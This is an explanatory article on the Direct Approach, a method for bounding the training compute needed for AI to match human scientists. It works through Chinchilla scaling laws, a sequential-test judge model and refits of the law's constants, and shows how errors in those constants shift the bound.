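# Scaling Laws and the Compute Needed for Transformative AI: Limits of the Direct Approach

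## The Direct Approach and the ideas it uses

The Direct Approach is a method for estimating an upper bound on the computation needed to train an AI model that matches human experts at a task. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI, set it out in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). They wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed. Their main example of a task is scientific research, specifically writing scientific papers.

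Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a language model's accuracy from its size and the amount of text it learns from. When Barnett and Besiroglu wrote, the best-measured scaling law described models that learn from general internet text, and Barnett knew of no equivalent for scientific work, so they used the internet law. Their ceiling for research therefore depends on the assumption that, with scale, models improve at science about as fast as they improve at predicting web text.

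### Loss and the Chinchilla law

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, measures how well the model predicts these tokens. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over a large amount of text the model has not seen, and its unit is the nat. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that gave each a probability of one seventh would have a loss of 1.95 nats.

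No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", even a perfect predictor has to divide probability between "tea" and "coffee". The irreducible loss is the part that remains at any scale, and a model's reducible loss is whatever it has above that. The irreducible loss depends on the training distribution, which is the kind of data a model learns from, described by its statistics. It is near zero for a log file that repeats one line forever and very high for a list of random passwords. Web pages and scientific papers lie somewhere in between, and their irreducible losses need not be equal.

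Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. A common rule of thumb estimates it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Developers with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Compute-optimal training uses the split between model size and data that gives the lowest loss for that budget.

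Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind looked for that split in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the losses. They then built a model called Chinchilla to test the result, and the formula has taken its name:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss that the formula predicts.
- E is the irreducible loss.
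- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited data.
- A and B are constants that set how large those two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink.

*Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 walk-through of the method by the AI scenario research group Convergence Analysis, lists DeepMind's fitted values as E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Epoch's online version of the forecast gives A as 306, which looks like a mistake.

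Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter, using roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. With the constants above, its limited size adds about 0.08 nats to the loss and its limited data about 0.16. The predicted loss is 1.94 nats, of which only a quarter of a nat is reducible. If a developer always splits compute optimally between model size and data, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining reducible loss.

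The fitted constants strongly affect how developers should divide compute between model size and training text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares two studies that gave developers conflicting advice, DeepMind's Chinchilla study and an earlier one by Kaplan and colleagues (2020). Kaplan's figures imply that developers with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on almost twice as much text. The Chinchilla constants imply a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text.

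Researchers estimate these constants by training models across a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in size and data and then fitting a curve to the results. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, found that 45 gave a quantified law but only 28 described how they fitted the curve, and 19 supplied their analysis code. Even a careful fit has limited scope, because standard scaling laws apply only to the data distribution the models trained on (*Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, 2024).

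### Where the method came from

Barnett had made a simpler forecast in 2021, in *Forecasting progress in language models*. It uses perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 7 is as uncertain, on average, as someone picking among seven equally likely tokens. Barnett drew a trend line through the perplexities that successive models had reached on public benchmarks and found that it would cross an estimate of "human-level" perplexity within a decade. Barnett presented this as a literal extrapolation and warned that it was not a considered personal view.

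The Chinchilla law exposed a problem with the human-level mark of 2021. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the post that introduced the Direct Approach, Barnett explains that this mark was in effect the entropy of natural text, the E in the formula. But the loss reaches E only when N and D are both infinite, so the law, taken at face value, would put human-level performance out of reach of any finite computer. Barnett therefore proposed that human-level performance arrives at some small distance above E. The 2023 report is an attempt to estimate that distance from how much text a judge would have to read before telling the model's writing from a person's. The closer the loss is to E, the more text the judge needs.

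The other starting point was Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), a forecast that Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to improve on. It estimates the compute needed for transformative AI from six biological "anchors", drawn from such things as brains and evolution. Barnett and Besiroglu say the combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, a range too wide to rule out much. They also complain that nobody can check a model of this type along the way, because it forecasts human-level AI but no earlier milestones.

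Cotra had considered extrapolating AI performance directly but set the idea aside. Cotra thought nobody could say what the vertical axis of such a chart measured, because "impressiveness" means different things to different people. Barnett in effect answers this objection by proposing to put the loss on the vertical axis, since scaling laws already predict it, and then find the loss at which a model does the task as well as a person. The name "Direct Approach" comes from using scaling laws directly in this way.

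Barnett claimed that the method has some advantages over the biological anchors. It has fewer free parameters, and it applies to any task in which a model produces a sequence. Because this includes tasks that machines mastered long ago, the method can be tested. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest calculating the ceiling for tic-tac-toe, chess and Go and comparing it with the compute that successful programs used, but they had not done this when they published. Barnett wrote that the most likely outcome was that the framework would prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, but that the existing models were probably worse.

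### Why science is the threshold

To get a number from the method, a forecaster has to choose a task. Epoch's blog post "The Direct Approach" (2023), as quoted by Convergence Analysis, says the authors chose science because they thought automating it was the most likely way for a purely software system to be transformative. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the online version of the forecast, gives the economic argument that cheap automation of a task like research would probably speed up economic growth considerably.

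Papers also suit the calculation, which needs a text output and a length over which that text has to hold up under inspection. That length is easy to find for papers, whereas a task such as running a company offers no such figure. Epoch used a study of 120 million papers, which found that the average paper in 2014 was 8.4 pages long, and assumed 500 words per page, which comes to about 5,600 tokens.

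Barnett knew that research involves proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and collecting data as well as writing up the results. He argues in the post that a process that reliably produces good, honest papers must also carry out the other steps. Whether this holds for a model that has learned from finished papers is a separate dispute that the choice of scaling law does not settle.

### What "soft upper bound" claims

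The method rests on the principle that indistinguishability implies competence. If no judge, however skilled, can tell a model's papers from those of human scientists, then the model's science has no systematic defect that the human papers lack, because a judge could use such a defect to pick out the model's papers. Barnett and Besiroglu stress that a competent model need not be indistinguishable from a human, since a Go program can play extremely well in a style that nobody would mistake for a human's. Imitating people well enough is therefore sufficient but not necessary for doing a task, so the compute needed for the imitation is an upper bound on the compute needed for the task.

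Barnett and Besiroglu call the ceiling a soft upper bound. If the scaling law and the other inputs are right, the compute actually required should not exceed it. The requirement may be much lower, because someone may find a way to automate research that needs less compute than training a model to copy researchers. Convergence Analysis adds that AI might also transform society in ways other than through science, before it can pass for a scientist.

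Assuming 2022 algorithms, Barnett read the calculation as supporting a hard upper bound of about 10^40 FLOP, with a personal central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35. The largest training run at the time used around 10^25 FLOP. A Direct Approach figure such as 10^35 is an upper bound on the compute an AI scientist will need, rather than an estimate of that amount, and it holds only if the approach's assumptions do.

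No one knows how far the upper bound is above the real requirement. Barnett conceded in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that the gap might be large enough to make the method "fairly useless". Epoch AI was more optimistic. It thought the gap was unlikely to exceed a few orders of magnitude as long as the leading systems remained autoregressive models, which produce their output one token at a time. In July 2023 it added a correction for the gap to its online forecast. The correction multiplies each estimate's distance from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths, a fraction based on judgement rather than measurement. For example, an estimate of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30 FLOP.

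This kind of correction accounts for methods that need less compute, which can only lower the true requirement, so the upper bound stays valid. An error in the scaling law is more serious because it shifts the upper bound itself, up or down. If the reducible loss falls more slowly on scientific text than on web text, imitating scientists could take more compute than the calculated maximum. A more efficient method might still keep the real requirement below that figure, but the calculation would no longer guarantee it. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the method for Epoch, expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether scaling laws would continue as they had, and was content with a forecast explicitly conditional on their doing so. That condition covers the same law at larger scales, but applying the method to research also requires the law to hold for a different kind of text.

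### The missing law for science

In the abstract of their 2023 report, Barnett and Besiroglu describe their method as something to combine with scaling laws measured on economically valuable tasks. They had no such law for research tasks, so they used the Chinchilla law instead. They acknowledge that this law strictly applies only to the model and dataset that Hoffmann and colleagues used. Epoch AI's online forecast allows for some error in the constants, for instance by letting each exponent vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, but it centres these ranges on the values for internet text.

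According to Convergence Analysis, Epoch defends the substitution by arguing that there is no reason to expect the relationship to fail for scientific text. Epoch is more cautious in the blog post's questions and answers, where it presents the whole calculation as a theoretical framework for thinking about timelines and says nobody should rely on its bottom line. Convergence Analysis lists the move from internet text to scientific text among the open questions. Barnett and Besiroglu give Epoch's argument some support by pointing out that power laws of the same general shape fit models of several other kinds of data. This is a reason to expect a power law for scientific text too, but it doesn't determine the constants, and the ceiling depends on them.

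Barnett was more cautious, warning in the post that a law derived from scaling one class of models on internet data may be a poor guide to how hard it is to learn scientific reasoning, and that a firmer answer would need scaling data from better sources. In the comments, a reader asked why the loss on random internet text should be the same as on scientific papers, since loss differs between domains and scaling laws probably do too. Barnett basically agreed. The post used the Chinchilla results because they were the best data available on scaling language models, and the first draft had contained no results until someone suggested that a preliminary chart would make it more interesting. When another reader raised the same worry, Barnett replied that it would be good to know how models scale when they train on scientific tasks, and to include that in the forecast, but that no such data were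 available.

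## How prediction error is turned into a compute bound

Barnett and Besiroglu use a length of text to calculate the loss a model must reach, then use that loss to calculate an amount of compute.

### Reducible loss as a divergence

At any point in a text, human authors continue with some tokens more often than others. Call these frequencies p, and call the probabilities that a model assigns to the same tokens q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the model is from the authors:

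D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

The sum runs over every possible next token x. The divergence is zero if the model's probabilities match the authors' frequencies exactly, and positive otherwise. A standard identity splits the loss into the entropy of the authors' choices, H(p), which is their own unpredictability, and this divergence:

L = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Suppose writers follow "she ordered a cup of" with "tea" and "coffee" equally often, while a model assigns 80 percent probability to "tea" and 20 percent to "coffee". The entropy of the writers' choices is 0.693 nats. The model's average loss is 0.916 nats, and the extra 0.223 is the KL divergence.

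The Chinchilla law has the same form, so Barnett and Besiroglu treat its reducible loss, L − E, as the divergence per token. This requires E to be the entropy of the text, as Hoffmann and colleagues intended. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* objected that E is only the limit that one architecture and training regime can reach on one kind of data. Barnett agreed, but replied that the limit should equal the entropy if the models can represent a wide enough range of functions. He conceded that real models probably fall short of this, partly because they can use only a limited amount of preceding text.

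### How a judge accumulates evidence

The divergence also determines how quickly a reader can tell a model's text from a human's. An ideal judge knows both p and q and receives a text that is equally likely to come from a human or the model. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds that a human wrote the text by the probability that a human would have written that token, divided by the probability that the model would have. The judge stops once the odds reach a fixed level r in favor of either source. This is the sequential probability ratio test, which goes back at least to a 1945 paper by the statistician Abraham Wald.

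Here is a short run with invented probabilities and a judge who stops at odds of 10 to 1:

| Token | Probability from a human | Probability from the model | Ratio | Odds in favour of a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| measured | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| the | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 |
| melting | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3 | 4.5 to 1 |
| point | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
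| twice | 0.010 | 0.004 | 2.5 | 11.25 to 1 |

The odds pass 10 to 1 at the word "twice", and the judge decides that a human wrote the text. The word "measured" had lowered the odds, and "point" had left them unchanged because humans and the model were equally likely to write it.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each token adds ln(p/q) to a running total that starts at zero, and the judge stops at +ln(r) or −ln(r). If a human wrote the text, the total rises by an average of L − E per token, which is the KL divergence, so an ideal judge needs about ln(r)/(L − E) tokens. For odds of 10 to 1, ln(r) is 2.30. Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats, so an ideal judge would need about nine tokens of its writing on average. Some texts take much longer than others because the running total moves like a random walk with a drift, as Liu (2024) points out in *Predicting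 AGI by the Turing Test*, an essay that simplifies the derivation.

If the model wrote the text, the total drifts downwards instead, at a rate equal to the divergence in the other direction, D(q‖p). The two rates generally differ, and in the example of tea and coffee they are 0.223 and 0.193. The training loss gives only the rate for human text. Liu uses that rate for both cases, and this approximation improves as the model gets closer to the human.

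No human judge knows the exact probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with a slowdown factor, s, which is how many times more text a human needs than the ideal judge. They model a human who draws the right conclusion from each token but moves the log-odds by only 1/s of the proper amount. They also consider a judge who notices only a fraction of the evidence and weighs that part perfectly, and on average this leads to the same result. In Liu's simplified form, the number of tokens the judge needs is

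k ≈ s · ln(r)/(L − E)

Barnett and Besiroglu call this number the model's k-performance. In their example, a grandmaster would need 250 moves on average to tell a chess model's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end well before that, so the model should play at about grandmaster level. For text, Liu quotes a median slowdown of 53.1, which comes from a poll of opinion inside Epoch rather than a measurement. With s = 53, a human judge would need about 500 tokens to tell Chinchilla's writing from a person's.

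### From loss to compute

Rearranging the formula gives L − E = s · ln(r)/k, where L is the loss a model must reach for a text of k tokens. The last step is to find the smallest training run that reaches this loss.

A developer with a compute budget C wants the model size N and number of training tokens D that make A/N^α + B/D^β as small as possible, subject to 6ND = C. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) writes out the algebra. Replace D with C/(6N), differentiate with respect to N, and set the result to zero. This gives

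αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, making the model slightly larger would lower one term by as much as the smaller dataset would raise the other. Combining the condition with 6ND = C gives the solution that Hoffmann and colleagues published:

- N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))
- D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β))
- G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With their rounded constants, G is 1.34. Putting the optimal N and D back into the law leaves 367/(C/6)^0.1535 for the limited model size and 446/(C/6)^0.1535 for the limited data. Both terms have the same exponent, αβ/(α+β), so they add up to a single power law:

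L − E ≈ 1071/C^0.1535

Liu rounds this to 1070/C^0.154. In Barnett and Besiroglu's report, G is missing its exponent, 1/(α+β). Using their G would raise the compute needed for a given loss by less than half a percent, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum.

Setting the two expressions for L − E equal to each other gives the compute for a text of any length:

C ≈ (1071 · k/(s · ln r))^6.51

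### A paper of 5,600 tokens

The average scientific paper is 5,600 tokens long. With a slowdown of 53 and a judge who stops at odds of 10 to 1, the reducible loss for a paper of that length must fall to 53 × ln(10)/5,600 = 0.0218 nats per token, about an eleventh of Chinchilla's.

Reaching that loss takes (1071/0.0218)^6.51, or about 3.6 × 10^30 FLOP. The optimal split is a model with 3.8 × 10^13 parameters (N) trained on 1.6 × 10^16 tokens (D). As a check, 6 × N × D gives 3.6 × 10^30 FLOP. The limited model size adds 0.0098 nats to the loss and the limited data adds 0.0120, for the required total of 0.0218.

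The first digit of the estimate is not reliable. Liu's rounded formula gives 2.9 × 10^30 FLOP. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded exponents from comments in their paper's source files, and those exponents give 2.0 × 10^30. Its own refit of the law gives about 4 × 10^28. "About 3 × 10^30" is a fair summary of what the original law implies. That is several million times Chinchilla's training compute, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law's predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens. Training would also require about 11,000 times as much text as Chinchilla used, and whether that much exists is a separate question.

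The required compute rises steeply with the length of the text because the exponent on length, 6.51, equals 1/α + 1/β, and both α and β are small. Doubling the length multiplies the compute by about 90, close to Liu's rule of thumb that a hundred times the compute doubles the length a model can sustain. Ten times the length takes about 3.3 million times the compute. With the same judge, 560 tokens would need about 10^24 FLOP and 56,000 tokens about 10^37.

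The slowdown factor has the opposite effect, because only the ratio k/s enters the formula. With a more perceptive judge, whose slowdown is 10, the requirement for the 5,600-token paper would rise to about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Liu uses this slowdown for a 4,000-word paper and estimates that the training run would cost 200 years of world output. Liu concludes that the first AI scientist will almost certainly not be a scaled-up version of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models.

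The compute estimate depends heavily on the judge's stopping rule. A judge who waits for 99 percent confidence, or odds of 99 to 1, reads twice as much as one who stops at 10 to 1, so a model needs about 90 times less compute to go undetected for 5,600 tokens. The simplified formula also leaves out the judge's mistakes. A judge who stops at 10 to 1 will be wrong about one time in eleven. Barnett and Besiroglu's full expression allows for this, which shortens the average reading length by 18 percent. To make up the difference, the model would need nearly four times the compute, about 1.3 × 10^31 FLOP.

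### Where the calculation needs a law for science

The argument about the judge works for any sequence of tokens. The calculation depends on web text only through the formula L − E ≈ 1071/C^0.1535, whose coefficient and exponent both come from Hoffmann and colleagues' constants. An upper bound on the compute needed for scientific research would require replacing this formula with a scaling law fitted to scientific text.

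The irreducible loss E appears nowhere in the final formula for compute, so a difference in E between papers and web pages would by itself leave the ceiling where it is. What matters is how quickly the reducible loss on papers shrinks as compute grows, which depends on A, B, α and β. (A judge's slowdown might also differ between kinds of text. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment that would test this.)

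Hoffmann and colleagues also repeated part of their analysis on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and on computer code from GitHub. In both cases they found that developers should increase model size and data in roughly equal proportions, and they suggested that their results do not depend on the dataset. But this finding does little to fix the ceiling, because it concerns how to divide a budget, and the best division depends only on the ratio between α and β. Developers should scale size and data equally whether both exponents are 0.35 or both are 0.20, yet compute would grow as the 5.7th power of the text's length in the first case and as the 10th power in the second.

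Researchers who need actual losses refit the law to their own data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) did so for C4, because Hoffmann and colleagues had not published the constants for that dataset, and got 0.353 for both exponents. With the C4 constants, the 5,600-token example needs about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, some 90 times less than with the original ones. This gap can't all be attributed to the change of dataset, because Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the original data gives almost the same figure. A comparison between web text and scientific papers would have the same problem, and would need equally careful fits to both datasets.

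### Long texts

The judge's test is simplest when every token is an independent draw from the same distribution. Words in a paper are not drawn this way, so Barnett and Besiroglu make two further assumptions. They assume that language is stationary, meaning its statistics are the same wherever in the text one starts reading. They also assume that it is ergodic, meaning a single, sufficiently long text has the same averages as the whole population of texts. Liu describes an ergodic speaker as someone who never gets stuck in one sub-language of English.

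If language is stationary and ergodic, the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem guarantees that a model's average surprise per token over one long text converges to the model's cross-entropy loss. The evidence in k tokens is then approximately k × (L − E), so the formula for independent draws still works. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language is neither, since a word may depend on others arbitrarily far back, but they think the approximation may still be useful.

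Scientific papers don't fit this assumption well. An abstract reads differently from a list of references, a paper on chemistry doesn't switch to contract law, and a conclusion has to agree with a method described thousands of tokens earlier. One commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* suspected that the two assumptions leave out much of what makes it hard to pass for a human. The commenter saw a text as the continuation of a longer sequence that began with events in the world, or with earlier text that the model can no longer see. The commenter thought that changes to training could fix the problem, but that the current assumptions probably make transformative AI look closer than it is.

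Some experimental evidence supports this worry. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured how well four language models predicted the next token of real text as the amount of preceding text grew. On web pages, the predictions kept improving out to about 10,000 characters, the longest context tested, with no sign of levelling off. Predictions improved similarly on Wikipedia articles but seemed to reach a plateau on poems. None of the collections consisted of scientific papers. At 4.5 characters per token, 10,000 characters is about 2,200 tokens, less than half the length of the 5,600-token paper.

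Scheibner and colleagues also tracked one of the models, which they had trained themselves, during training. Its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while its predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly. Because the overall loss averages over both, a model could have a low loss and still be weak at the long-range consistency that a judge would look for in a paper.

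Long-range structure also affects what E means. Hoffmann and colleagues define their loss for sequences up to a maximum length, so E is at best the entropy of text when the reader can look back only that far. If a reader with the whole paper in view could predict it better, its true entropy is lower than E, and L − E understates the divergence. In the worked example, the target loss is only 0.0218 nats above E. If the true entropy were 0.0218 nats (1.3 percent) below E, then by this law no finite amount of compute would bring the model close enough to the human authors.

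The best answer to the objection is that the judge's test doesn't require stationary or ergodic text. The expected evidence over a passage of fixed length is the sum of the divergences at each position, even if the text's statistics change. Researchers could therefore measure losses over complete papers, using models that can take in a whole paper at once. The average loss would then include every long-range error, and the calculation could use a scaling law fitted to those losses. This answers the objection in principle, but the missing law for science would then have to cover full-length papers as well as the right subject matter.

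Differences between texts are a smaller problem. Liu notes that a non-ergodic source can be split into ergodic ones, for example one for each field or style, and that the theorem applies to each. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers a related explanation for the slow improvement with context, attributing most of the improvement to the reader gradually working out the text's particular "grammar", in a broad sense. If this is right, a model that can read long contexts could learn to do this too, and long papers need not keep presenting new kinds of difficulty. The evidence is limited, because the theory fits the measurements about equally well over a wide range of its settings.

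Existing measurements are too coarse to settle this. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that estimates of the entropy of language converge extremely slowly, so it remains unclear whether observed trends would persist in much longer texts. The worked example requires a reducible loss equivalent to about 0.007 bits per character, but *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* puts the noise in the long-context measurements at about 0.02 bits per character, nearly three times as much.

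## How errors in a scaling law change the bound

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, a model needs about 3 × 10^30 FLOP to pass for a human over a 5,600-token paper. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to the same training runs, and with their constants the model needs about 4 × 10^28 FLOP. The bound fell by about two orders of magnitude, even though the formula, the judge and the length of the paper stayed the same.

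### Refitting the Chinchilla law

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they worked from a figure in the Chinchilla paper. Each dot in the figure is one trained model. Its position shows the model's size and training compute, and its colour shows the final loss. They read the positions and colours from the figure's vector graphics and recovered 245 of the 400 or more training runs. The colour scale has only 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01 nats, which is nearly half the reducible loss allowed in the 5,600-token example.

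The team set aside five runs that used very little training text for the size of the model, because the formula fitted them badly. Some had losses up to 70 percent higher than models with similar compute. The team then used an optimiser to search from many initial guesses for the five constants that best reproduced the other 240 losses. To estimate the error in each constant, they drew 4,000 random resamples of the 240 runs and refitted the formula to each one.

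| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The published constants fit the data poorly for two reasons. The paper rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The original optimiser also stopped before it reached the best fit, because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them, which triggered its stopping rule too early. One of their lead authors later confirmed this.

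The early stopping also made the original error bars far too narrow. The optimiser had barely moved from its starting point on each resample, so every resample gave nearly the same estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the optimal model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require roughly 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. The refit puts the power at 0.513, with an interval about 50 times as wide.

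The refit also resolves a contradiction in the original paper. The published constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, which their other two methods supported. The refitted constants also give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* likewise found that the advice on dividing a compute budget holds up when the analysis is perturbed. The ceiling is not robust to such changes.

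### From new constants to a new ceiling

With the refitted constants, the reducible loss of an optimally trained model is about 2708/C^0.178, compared with 1071/C^0.1535 under the original constants. Setting this equal to the target of 0.0218 nats gives about 4 × 10^28 FLOP. The model would have 2.1 × 10^13 parameters, a little over half as many as before. It would train on 2.9 × 10^14 tokens, about one fiftieth of the original amount, so most of the reduction in compute comes from needing less text.

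How well a law fits the measured losses is a poor guide to how far off its ceiling may be. Rounding causes most of the misfit between the published constants and the data, but undoing it lowers the ceiling by less than half. The remaining misfit is hard to see on a plot, but correcting it lowers the ceiling by another factor of about 50. Restoring the five excluded runs, out of 245, raises β to 0.45 and lowers the ceiling by an order of magnitude, to about 4 × 10^27.

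Convergence Analysis ran the Direct Approach's Python notebook with both sets of constants to test the effect on the full forecast. The median compute for transformative AI fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, to the nearest order of magnitude. The median arrival date moved from 2054 to 2044, and the probability of arrival by 2030 rose from 10 to 19 percent. Including the five outliers made the dates earlier still. Convergence Analysis warned against treating these results as an updated forecast, because the notebook appears to use different assumptions about the judge and the text from Epoch's online version, which had a median arrival date of 2033. The compute medians are also not directly comparable with the 5,600-token example, but the shift between them is about the same size as the shift in that example.

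### Changing one quantity at a time

The refit changed all five constants at once. Their effects are easier to separate if the law starts from the reducible loss at 10^22 FLOP, a level of compute not far above the runs that Hoffmann and colleagues used:

L − E = R · (C/10^22)^(−γ)

Here R is the reducible loss at 10^22 FLOP, and γ is the compute exponent, which sets how fast that loss shrinks. The original constants give R = 0.449 nats and γ = 0.1535. Solving for the compute that brings the reducible loss down to 0.0218 nats gives

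C = 10^22 · (R/0.0218)^(1/γ)

The loss has to fall by a factor of about 21. The ceiling depends on that factor raised to the power 1/γ, so a small change in γ changes the ceiling a lot. The table shows the ceiling for several values of γ, first with the original R and then with R doubled.

| Compute exponent γ | Ceiling with R = 0.449 (FLOP) | Ceiling with R = 0.897 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10^35.1 | 10^38.1 |
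| 0.125 | 10^32.5 | 10^34.9 |
| 0.1535 | 10^30.6 | 10^32.5 |
| 0.20 | 10^28.6 | 10^30.1 |

The ceiling is six and a half orders of magnitude higher with an exponent of 0.10 than with 0.20, even though every law in the first column predicts the same loss at 10^22 FLOP. Doubling the reducible loss raises the ceiling by about two orders of magnitude at the original exponent, and by three at 0.10, where the loss falls more slowly and so takes more compute to halve.

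These figures show how accurate a law has to be to give the ceiling to within a factor of ten in either direction. If γ is known exactly, R can be about 30 percent too low or 40 percent too high. If R is known exactly, the true γ has to lie between about 0.138 and 0.174, so an error of little more than a tenth makes the ceiling wrong by more than a factor of ten. The refit lowers R to 0.324 and raises γ to 0.178, and each change lowers the ceiling by a factor of about ten.

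The irreducible loss E does not appear in the formula for C, but it affects both R and γ. Researchers measure only the total loss and must infer the irreducible part. At 10^22 FLOP, the published constants and the refit both predict a total loss of about 2.14 nats. The published constants split this into 1.69 irreducible and 0.45 reducible, and the refit splits it into 1.82 and 0.32. The difference in E, 0.13 nats, is nearly six times the target of 0.022 nats. A higher E also makes the fitted exponent steeper, because the same drop in total loss is a larger fraction of the reducible loss.

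Uncertainty about E also makes it hard to tell when a model has reached the target. The required total loss is 1.71 nats with the published constants and 1.84 with the refit. A model with a measured loss of 1.80 would have five times the target reducible loss under the published constants, but under the refit it would be below the floor E, which is impossible under the law. The refit's standard error for E, 0.03 nats, is larger than the target reducible loss.

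The refit's statistical errors have a smaller effect on the compute estimate. If E, α and β all rise by one standard error while the total loss at 10^22 FLOP stays fixed, the ceiling becomes about 1 × 10^28 FLOP. If they all fall by one standard error, it becomes about 1.6 × 10^29. The original estimate of 3 × 10^30 lies well outside this range, which assumes that the formula is right and that the five outliers should be excluded.

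### Adding two orders of magnitude for harder data

In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Barnett proposed a correction for the difference between internet text and harder material. Barnett argues that power laws for different kinds of data often have quite different coefficients but very similar exponents. If so, the error is a roughly constant factor, and a forecaster can allow for it by adding, for example, two orders of magnitude of compute.

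If the exponent stays at 0.1535, multiplying the compute by 100 makes up for a reducible loss that is 2.03 times as large at every scale. The correction therefore covers harder data on which models have about twice the reducible loss they have on web text but improve at the same rate.

An exponent of 0.124 instead of 0.1535 would require the whole correction, even if the reducible loss at 10^22 FLOP were no higher than on web text. No fixed correction can offset a different exponent at every target, because the gap between the two laws widens as the target gets stricter. With an exponent of 0.125, a 5,600-token paper requires about two more orders of magnitude of compute, and a text ten times as long requires about 3.4 more. The argument therefore depends on the claim that exponents are similar, which researchers can test on other kinds of data.

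Barnett's conclusion left a larger margin for error. After allowing for harder data, Barnett thought that fewer than about 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough to match humans over texts longer than the average scientific manuscript, using 2022 algorithms. Compared with the 5,600-token example, the reducible loss could be nearly five times as large, or the exponent as low as 0.10, before the requirement exceeded that figure. Not all of this margin is available for errors in the scaling law, because a more perceptive judge would also raise the requirement.

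A difference in exponents can be hard to see in ordinary test results. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that researchers usually measure scaling on aggregate test sets, which give clean trends by averaging over very different kinds of text. They trained 255 models, using 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP each, to track how the gaps in performance between those kinds of text change with scale. A law can fit the average well even if it describes none of the kinds of text in it. Scientific papers are a small part of the internet, so they could scale differently with little effect on the average.

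### When a ceiling stops being a ceiling

An error in the scaling law can make the upper bound false only if it leads to an underestimate of the compute needed to imitate scientists. Suppose scientific papers have the same reducible loss as web text at 10^22 FLOP, but their exponent is 0.125. Imitating scientists would then take 10^32.5 FLOP, but a forecaster using the web-text law would set the upper bound at 10^30.6 FLOP. If automating research took at least 10^32 FLOP, that bound would be false.

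Now suppose papers are easier than web text, with an exponent of 0.20. The true ceiling is then 10^28.6 FLOP, so the announced ceiling of 10^30.6 is about 100 times too high. The announced ceiling is less precise but still correct, because any requirement below 10^28.6 is also below 10^30.6.

The refit corrected an error of this harmless kind. If its constants are right, the original ceiling of 3 × 10^30 FLOP was valid for web text, though looser than it needed to be. A refit that raised the compute estimate would have invalidated the ceiling. Barnett's two orders of magnitude at least err on the safe side. A forecaster who wants an upper bound should calculate it from the least favourable law consistent with the data, because the best-fitting law gives a central estimate of the compute needed for imitation, and the true figure could easily be higher.

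### How reliably researchers fit scaling laws

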